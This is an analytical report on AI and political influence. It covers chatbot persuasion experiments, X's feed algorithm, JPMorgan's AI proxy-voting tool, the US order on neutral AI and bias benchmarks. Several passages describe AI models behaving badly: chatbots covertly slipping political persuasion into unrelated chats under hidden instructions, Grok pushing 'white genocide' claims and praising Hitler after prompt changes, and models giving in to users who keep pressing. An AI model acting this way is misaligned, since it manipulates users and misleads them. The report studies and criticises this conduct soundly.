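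Attention probably explains much of this. In a survey, people get paid to read a message and reply to it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to save for a car may skip a sentence about basic income because it doesn't help them save.

**Length and directness** matter too. In the open argument, the chatbot could give several reasons and answer objections. The hidden version had only a sentence or two, and when it argued against basic income, it often mentioned the benefits first. Participants whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Several brief mentions may not persuade people as much as one full argument.

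Timing may also have mattered. The surveys measured opinions within minutes, but participants in the field experiment might have last read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity for a conversation about it within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly choose who had a recent opportunity.

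Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. If the 40% who never saw a mention accounted for all of it, the rest should have moved about as much as people in the open argument. But Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations for people who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the hidden instructions.

People also seldom discuss elections with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These small shares can be misleading because each person has many conversations. On the researchers' own service, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, or nearly one for every two, though a few enthusiasts may account for many of them.

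Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their result is good evidence for that when a company slips political remarks into unrelated conversations, but weaker evidence when a voter photographs her ballot and asks Claude how to vote. She has raised the subject herself, wants a detailed answer and may act on it within days, so her situation is in some ways closer to the survey experiments. But she can also ask for the other side or close the window, and she may already have firm political views. None of these experiments tested what happens when voters choose to ask for advice.

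### From changed opinions to election results

The average on a preference scale can shift by 3.9 points without any voter switching sides. Suppose 100 Trump supporters all move from 90 to 86 on the 100-point scale. The average falls by 4 points, but they all still prefer Trump. If instead four supporters move from 100 to 0 and the other 96 stay where they are, the average also falls by 4 points, but Trump probably loses four votes.

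Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. After the conversations, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. These figures come closer to measuring actual votes, but people answered just after the conversation, with weeks of campaigning left. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They add that, outside an experiment, voters receive many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

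Small effects can still matter when many people use the same product. Suppose 10 million people vote, 1.5 million of them (15%) ask a chatbot about the election, and 1 in 100 of those who ask switches from candidate A to candidate B because of the answer. A loses 15,000 votes and B gains 15,000, so the margin moves by 30,000. If A would otherwise have won by 20,000 votes, B wins by 10,000.

The 1-in-100 rate is invented. It happens to match the 1-point shift in the imaginary referendum, but that estimate was uncertain and concerned a policy few people had thought much about. The result also depends on how many people ask a chatbot. In mid-October, 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information. If the same share of the voters asked, the 1-in-100 rate would move the margin by 16,000 votes.

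Opposing chatbots could cancel each other out. If one chatbot persuades 7,500 people to switch from A to B and another persuades 7,500 to switch from B to A, the margin stays the same even though 15,000 people have changed their vote. The net effect depends on how many people use each chatbot. Suppose both are equally persuasive, but 80% of the 1.5 million people use the one that favours B. Then 12,000 people switch to B and 3,000 switch to A, and the margin moves by 18,000 votes in B's favour.

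Competition between companies helps much less if their chatbots lean the same way. The chatbots tested in the Netherlands favoured the same two parties, so a voter who compared chatbots before the 2025 election could have received the same slanted advice twice.

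## AI in company decisions on news feeds and shareholder votes

Companies also use AI in ways that affect people who have not chosen to consult it, unlike a voter who sends a chatbot a photo of her ballot. On the social network X, a model orders the posts that users see. At JPMorgan's asset management business, which invests other people's money, an AI tool prepares research for votes on who runs large companies and how much those companies pay their executives.

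### How X ranks posts

The "For You" feed on X mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) explained how the feed works in notes to a code release in May 2026.

The software first collects recent posts from the accounts the user follows and searches the rest of X for posts that fit her history. For this search, a model turns her past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers match hers best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts she has blocked.

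A second model estimates how likely she is to take each of 15 actions if she sees a post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

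Whoever sets the weights can reorder the feed without touching any post. In this invented example, a like counts 1 and a block counts −20:

| Post | Like | Reply | Block | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| An angry post about immigration | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The angry post ranks above the photo only if replies count enough. X's notes give the formula but not the real weights. Wiedemann also notes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the weights seemed to be missing from the code. Outsiders can therefore see how X calculates a score, but not how much a reply counts compared with a like.

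### What "Grok-based" means

X calls the model that estimates these probabilities "Grok-based". According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X's engineers announced on 20 January 2026 that they had taken the model's architecture from Grok-1, an earlier language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ten days earlier, Musk had promised to publish the code and then publish it again every four weeks.

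X says its ranking model learns from what users liked, replied to and shared, and produces probabilities rather than text. According to Wiedemann, it is probably a specialised model and not the published Grok. A change to the Grok chatbot's system prompt would therefore probably not reorder the feed, even though the ranking model's name could suggest that the chatbot reads each post and decides whether people should see it.

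X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules of thumb from the system that ranks its feed. This makes a political tilt harder to trace. A model trained on millions of clicks may favour one side just because that side's supporters reply more. The company could also tilt the feed on purpose by changing the weights.

### A seven-week experiment on X

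Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a field experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. At the time, X let users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

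The table shows the difference between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed where they were, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
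| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The first group was fairly small (1,206 people), so the effect sizes are uncertain. The true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 points.

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of attitudes to policy and current news. That effect is larger than that of eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion and smaller than that of one open argument, though the studies asked about different subjects. The feed did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

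### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed and 32.0% of the chronological one.

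Liberal posts therefore outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, and the algorithm narrowed the gap. A user whose feed looked mostly liberal might not notice that the algorithm had added conservative posts. The algorithm had a bigger effect on which kinds of accounts appeared. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

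The experiment can't show whether anyone at X wanted this. At the time, Musk had owned the company for more than six months, but he did not publicly endorse Trump until about a year later. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought it. A system that selects posts people are likely to react to could produce such a tilt by itself.

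X has a commercial reason to keep people on the algorithmic feed, whatever its politics. People who switched to it were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X. In a later simulation, reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), giving everyone a chronological feed reduced reposts by an average of 1.5 per user, but reposts rose in about a third of the runs.

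### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms hardly affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the switch changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. Related Meta studies of like-minded content found no effect on attitudes either.

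The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, and doing that had no effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. For example, someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing his posts in the algorithmic feed will still see his posts in the chronological feed. Consistent with this explanation, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

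The two groups may also have differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had turned down X's default, and they tended to be older and better educated. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences but could not adjust for personality. Someone who wants control over her feed might react more strongly when she loses it. The result also comes from the minority who had avoided the algorithm, so it doesn't directly show how much the algorithm had already changed everyone else.

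Other experiments on X had mixed results. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the two feeds among 243 people over three weeks and found their attitudes stayed largely stable. The sample was probably too small to detect a shift of a few points. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this changed how participants felt about the opposing party. So the order of posts can affect feelings that X's own algorithm did not measurably change.

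All of these results come from older systems. Gauthier and colleagues finished collecting data in September 2023, more than two years before X announced the Grok-based ranking model. The tilt they found may since have grown, disappeared or reversed, and researchers can't tell which from the published code without the weights and the full model. They would have to repeat the experiment on the current feed, preferably more than once, because X can change the system at any time without telling them.

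### JPMorgan's replacement for proxy advisers

Shareholders can vote at a company's annual meeting. Most savers hold shares through a fund or a pension, and the firm that manages the money usually votes for them. This is called *proxy voting*. Large managers have to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year, so many pay a *proxy adviser* to research them and recommend how to vote. Two companies, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of this market by 2024, according to Banking Dive.

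On 7 January 2026, news organisations reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. The Reuters report *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Saini, 2026) describes an internal memo about the replacement, an AI tool called Proxy IQ that collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. The memo called JPMorgan the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside advisers for its American votes.

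The decision had a political background. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had long criticised the advisers' influence. In a December 2025 order, President Trump accused them of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and told regulators to increase oversight. ISS and Glass Lewis deny wrongdoing.

JPMorgan stopped showing its staff the advisers' voting recommendations in the previous voting season, before it announced Proxy IQ, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). On 1 April 2026 it also stopped using the advisers' research and data on American companies, with exceptions for conflicts of interest and legal requirements. The firm now uses AI to assess company filings, gather data and summarise research.

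Reported figures for the money involved range from about $4 trillion to more than $7 trillion. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) uses the higher figure, which matches the $7.3 trillion in total client assets at JPMorgan's wider asset and wealth business. The asset manager itself oversaw $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025. More than half of that was in bonds and cash products, which usually carry no votes at annual meetings, and Proxy IQ covers only American companies. The shares whose votes it could affect must therefore be worth much less than $4.3 trillion, though still a very large sum.

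### Who casts the vote

Accounts differ on the role of JPMorgan's AI tool in shareholder votes. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* that JPMorgan would rely on AI to research companies and "make voting decisions". In *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) cite a Wall Street Journal report that the tool will manage voting and give recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments.

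J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave the decision with people. An employee called a proxy administrator is responsible for the votes, together with portfolio managers, analysts and corporate governance specialists. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and staff must document their reasons for overriding one. Staff judge other proposals, such as executive pay and climate resolutions, case by case, and can refer difficult ones to a committee. Outside services still deliver the votes, and decide some votes for funds that track a market index.

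These rules would stop the AI from casting a vote by itself, but the AI can still affect the result. Suppose a firm's guideline is to oppose directors who sit on too many boards. If the AI counts a seat that a director gave up last year, the firm may vote against her even though a person approved the vote. When summarising a pay plan, the AI might include the company's growth targets but leave out that the board can waive them. A portfolio manager who reads only the summary could then think the plan is stricter than it is.

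Staff have limited time to catch such mistakes. In 2025, JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and ended the year with 31 governance specialists, or more than 3,200 proposals per specialist. Over 1,100 investment professionals can help, and many votes are routine, but a specialist can't read every filing in full, which is the reason for having summaries.

Staff who get only a summary from the tool still have to work out how to vote, whereas they can simply accept a recommendation. JPMorgan hid the advisers' recommendations from its staff to protect the staff's independence, and that protection would be weaker if its own software now supplied recommendations.

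### How shareholder votes reach the public

Shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions, such as closing a factory or selling a business. These decisions affect employees, customers and neighbours, most of whom have no vote. The examples in JPMorgan's report date from 2025, before the switch to in-house AI research, so they show what shareholder votes can do but not how the AI affects those votes.

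An activist investor in the energy company Phillips 66 wanted four board seats and wanted the company to separate part of its business. J.P. Morgan Asset Management thought the refineries were badly run but was less convinced by the plan to break up the company. It voted for two of the activist's four candidates. Shareholders also elected two of the four, but only one of them was a candidate J.P. Morgan had backed. The people who work at the refineries or live near them had to accept the result.

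Shareholder votes on pay can affect who controls a company. In 2025, JPMorgan supported a Tesla pay plan that could give Elon Musk shares worth up to $1 trillion, and 79% of shareholders' votes were in favour. JPMorgan had worried about how much voting power Musk wanted, partly because he had reduced his stake by selling Tesla shares. He used the money to help buy Twitter, now X, which gave him control of its feed.

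JPMorgan voted against directors at 37 companies in 2025 because of climate concerns. One was Targa Resources, an American energy company that had not published enough about how it would cope with different levels of demand. JPMorgan also supported 20 shareholder resolutions on climate. Such resolutions often ask only for a report, but investors, journalists and campaigners can use the report to press for changes.

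Most shareholder votes are not close. Management's resolutions received average support of 95.6% in 2025 (Stewart, 2026, *US Proxy-Voting Trends*), while shareholder proposals received an average of 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). An AI tool that tilted one asset manager's votes would therefore usually not change the result. Many votes on pay and policy in the United States are also only advisory.

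Companies sometimes respond to investors' opposition even when they win the vote. In 2024, JPMorgan voted against bonuses at Takeda, a Japanese drug company. Shareholders approved the bonuses, but JPMorgan then held several meetings with Takeda, and the company added drug development milestones to its long-term pay plan. A tool that made a large investor object less often could weaken this kind of pressure without changing the result of any vote.

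### How one model could align many votes

One large investor can decide a close vote. If 52% of votes favour a proposal and an investor with 3% switches from for to against, the proposal fails with 49%. Three investors with 3% each could defeat a proposal that would otherwise have passed with 58%. They could do this without coordinating if they all relied on the same faulty summary.

Proxy advisers already create this risk. Daly, who directs the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described it in his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Many investment managers use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes. They can override these defaults, but Daly noted how much effort that takes. As a result, two advisers can influence votes across the market without needing to own any shares.

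Replacing proxy advisers with in-house tools could make voting more varied. If ten investment managers each built their own system with its own priorities, an error in one would not reach the other nine, which is an argument for JPMorgan's decision. But the benefit would shrink if all ten systems ran on the same vendor's language model, because they could all misread the same clause in a pay plan. Companies could also learn to write filings that this model summarises favourably.

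A shared AI tool could reduce disagreement within a firm. JPMorgan lets its portfolio managers vote differently on the same proposal, and in 2025 they did so 2,198 times, or on about 2% of proposals. In the vote on executive pay at Goldman Sachs, some JPMorgan managers supported the pay because they feared that a senior executive would leave, while others objected to an $80 million award for the chief executive that did not depend on performance. If every manager starts from an AI summary that stresses the risk of losing the executive, fewer may object.

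JPMorgan could check for this by comparing the number of split votes before and after April 2026. A fall would not prove that the AI caused it, since the proposals also change from year to year. A better test would be to give some portfolio managers the AI summary and others the original filing, then compare their votes. The firm could also keep every summary with the vote it informed. Its guidelines require it to keep staff-created documents that were important to a decision, but it is unclear whether an AI summary would count.

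In his speech, Daly spoke enthusiastically about an AI agent that could read hundreds of companies' voting documents and recommend votes based on an investor's values, "pretty much, for free". He said people would need to review its output and that it should support human judgement rather than replace it. But his warning about defaults applies to the agent too, because an investor who rarely overrides a proxy adviser may rarely override an AI. In July 2026, SEC staff were still working on policy for how investment managers vote, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

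## The US order on politically neutral AI models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to keep politically slanted language models out of the federal government. The order restricts only what agencies buy, but vendors sell much the same models to the public, so it could also change the chatbots that voters use.

### What the order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, lets agencies buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily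 find out about them.

The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a chatbot that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Its definition of DEI is much broader and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks why Black Americans are less likely to own homes, a model might mention systemic racism because many researchers do. The order does not settle whether that answer would be truthful or dogmatic.

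Vendors can be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt or test results. A company that openly told its model to favour free markets could therefore argue that it had complied, although the order also requires models to be neutral.

### Who judges neutrality

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must at least supply their acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes the vendor made to comply with the laws of any other government, which would include US states such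 as California as well as foreign countries such as China.

Each agency decides for itself whether a model is neutral, with no set passing score, so two departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

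The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took longer to settle its contract terms. Its March 2026 draft listed DEI as a forbidden dogma and let the government test models with benchmarks it did not have to disclose, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The final version, which became mandatory on 19 October, drops most of that language. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model that is accurate and objective, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

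But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. The contract terms also override the vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The day after those terms took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for applying the order and let them adapt the templates to each purchase (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

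### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that the administration had not imposed any by March 2026. There seem to be no reports since then of an agency cancelling a contract over a biased model.

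Hickok's own organisation had joined a complaint that xAI's chatbot Grok had made conspiratorial claims about South Africa and repeated talking points from Holocaust deniers. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok, which is available on a Pentagon platform that serves more than three million people. Hickok is an interested party, and the complaint does not prove that the government's version of Grok gave such answers. But it made a specific allegation under the administration's own rule, and she found no sign that any agency had reassessed the model.

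She also objects that vendors evaluate themselves and receive the complaints about their own products. This objection is mostly fair, although Vought's guidance requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report biased answers. A bigger gap is in existing contracts, which agencies have to change only "to the extent practicable". Most of the large vendors already had contracts when the guidance came out.

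### How the rule could reach the public's chatbots

Suppose a vendor worries that an agency will reject its model for a left-leaning answer on immigration. It could write a separate system prompt for the government, which takes little work and doesn't change the public's chatbot. It could also retrain the model and use the new version for everyone, so that it has only one model to maintain. Because the rules cover how a model is developed as well as how it is set up, they give vendors some reason to retrain.

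The federal government may not have a separate version. According to Hickok, it said the models on one shared platform had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". Trump also wanted the change to go further than federal purchases. When he signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

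The contracts bring in almost no money. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. That income is too small to make any company change its main product, but vendors presumably accept such prices because they hope for much larger contracts later, and those would give the government more influence.

There is no good evidence so far that the order has changed public chatbots. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted significantly with politics in Washington. Grok's owner had his own reasons for moving it to the right, so that shift may not have come from the order. In June 2026, eleven months after Trump signed the order, a Washington Post test found that the model behind ChatGPT still leaned left. Both tests could have missed a small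 shift, and companies can change their training without announcing it.

### A safeguard or a means of control

The order addresses a real problem, because a slant in a vendor's model can reach official briefings unnoticed. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests. The ban on partisan judgements covers only those that developers build in intentionally, so a vendor whose model picked up a bias from its training text does not violate it.

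Critics object that whoever holds office decides what counts as ideology. The order names only one dogma, which the president opposes. In August 2026, EPIC and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned that undefined standards could pressure developers to alter their models to suit a particular administration (EPIC, 2026). Vendors also disliked the terms, partly because many of them resell models they did not train. An industry coalition said such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

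The final terms calmed some critics. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" wording with "Hallelujah" (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less opportunity for political misuse, but said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

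One way to judge the rule is to consider how the other party could use it. A future president could leave the GSA terms unchanged and treat doubts about climate policy as the unsolicited ideology. People who would object to that have a reason to object to the rule now. This objection applies much less to the disclosure requirements, because a published system prompt is equally useful to critics of any government.

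### Why political neutrality is hard to measure

Neutrality can mean giving each side equal space, staying close to average public opinion, or following the evidence. A model that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would fail the order's requirement of truthfulness. Evidence alone cannot settle the abortion debate, and average public opinion on abortion differs between Texas and Sweden.

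One current method is to put political questions to several models and record whether each answer gives left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul (2026) did this for the Washington Post in June 2026, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions, more than two dozen in all, to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than right.

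A rerun on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, shows how much the results depend on the set-up. The Post had found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-only answers 43.3% of the time, and the rerun got 38.0% with the same method. The share then fell with each change:

| Set-up | Left-only answers from Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| The Post's method | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 16.7% |
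| No system prompt either | 9.3% |
| Only questions that clearly divide the parties | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning position and at least 30% of Republicans took the right-leaning one. This filter is reasonable because a model need not give equal space to a view that hardly anyone holds. With this filter, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 15.8%.

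The word limit is more debatable. A model with room for only one argument has to choose, and in the Post's test GPT-5.5 chose right-leaning arguments alone just once. The limit may therefore have revealed a lean that doesn't show in longer answers. Many people want short answers from a chatbot, so a word limit doesn't make the test unfair.

AI companies also test their own models for political bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models matching requests from opposing political sides and had AI graders compare the replies. Across 1,350 pairs of prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Two competitors, including Gemini, scored higher than Anthropic's own models, which is somewhat reassuring. But an AI grader may miss a slant it shares with the model it grades.

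Vetto, a company with its own benchmark, had models talk to simulated users of varied political views for 26 to 30 messages. Its ranking is quite different from the Post's:

| Model | One-sided left answers (the Post) | Conversations passed (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% at most | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini looks the most balanced of the three in one test and the least neutral in the other. Both results could be right, because the most common failure in Vetto's conversations was that models gave in to a user who kept pressing, and a test with one question and one answer can't detect this. An agency that wanted to reject a vendor could probably find a respectable benchmark that the vendor's model fails.

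### Direct control in China and at xAI

China's government regulates public chatbots directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

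An American vendor that dislikes the neutrality rule can give up its federal contracts and keep selling to everyone else, while a Chinese company that breaks the content rules risks losing its whole domestic market. The Chinese rules also require loyalty to a stated political system, but the American order at least calls for neutrality. Under both, officials still decide which political answers are unacceptable.

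A company's owner or staff can change a chatbot's politics without government involvement. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which added an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts.

In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok praised Hitler on X. The company removed the instruction and apologised. It said that other instructions, active for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

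Less extreme changes lasted longer. The New York Times, in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), put political questions to versions of Grok with different system prompts. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Users noticed the praise for Hitler within hours, but only a systematic test revealed the general shift. Requiring every vendor to publish its system prompts, with the date of each change, would make such shifts easier to trace.

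### Early access and the forced withdrawal of two models

In 2026 the US government gained stronger ways to influence vendors than its purchasing rules. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework. Under the framework, companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

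The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic had already been in conflict with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

The White House says it completed the framework on 1 August. It covers only closed models, whose weights the companies do not release, and officials described it as a check for security risks. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch now decides which companies can release their products. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, is suing for the documents and has an interest in describing the framework in strong terms. But the June withdrawal makes it hard for a company to regard the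 review as entirely voluntary.

None of this shows that officials have used early access or export controls to change a model's political answers, and there are good security reasons to test a powerful model before release. But together, these powers could influence a company without any threat. If it needs the government's goodwill to launch its next model, it may interpret a vague neutrality clause in the government's favor. That would be very hard to prove, because the only evidence might be an internal decision about how to train the model.

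Allen says the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part or its legal basis. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to disclose them. At the end of September, the White House also announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Outsiders also know little about the models the government already uses. Hickok found that, in March, the main federal AI website did not list which model versions xAI and OpenAI supplied.

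### What elites would do with cheaper persuasion

Influence over AI models would be most valuable to people in power if it let them change public opinion cheaply. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out what opinions people in power would then want the public to hold. The model's "elite" is whoever governs, whatever their motives.

In each period, the elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change at random. It needs the support of at least half the public to carry out either policy, and gains a benefit *H* if it succeeds. It can pay to move public support from a share *p* to a new share *p′*. The cost, *c*(*p′* − *p*), is the same in both directions and grows faster than the size of the shift, so a shift of 20 percentage points costs more than twice as much as a shift of 10.

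Suppose the benefit is 1 and the cost is 25 × (*p′* − *p*)². Policy A has 60% support, and the elite currently wants it too, but there is an even chance that it will want policy B in the next and final period. If the elite does nothing now, it may have to move opinion by 10 points later at a cost of 0.25, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it lowers support for A to about 57% now, the cost is 0.03, with an even chance of a further 0.11 later, for an expected total of about 0.08. The elite therefore does best by weakening support for A now, even though it still favours A.

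Kunievsky describes a "polarization pull", in which a single elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a divided public is the easiest to swing later. The easier persuasion becomes, the faster the elite moves opinion towards that split.

**Competition between two elites** can reverse this. In the second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. The next government could easily win over an evenly split public, so the current one may prefer to push opinion just out of its rival's reach. With the same numbers, the rival would shift opinion by at most 20 points, because 25 × 0.2² equals the benefit of 1, so support of about 70% would be safe.

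If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the rival could afford a shift of 40 points, and the current government would need about 90% support to be safe. If the cost fell further, no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion then moves back to an even split, so falling costs can first unite the public and later divide it.

The model isn't backed by data, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that persuasion always works if someone pays for it, and leaves out journalists, friends and citizens who push back. Eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion had only a small effect, which suggests that persuasion may not have become much cheaper yet. The model also defines "polarisation" only as an even split, so a country could be fully polarised without people disliking each other.

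Kunievsky also assumes that only the elite in power can shift opinion, and that both elites face the same costs when they govern. These assumptions fit a purchasing rule fairly well, because the next government inherits it. The model does not cover a company owner who supports one party, because he keeps control of his chatbot whoever wins the election.

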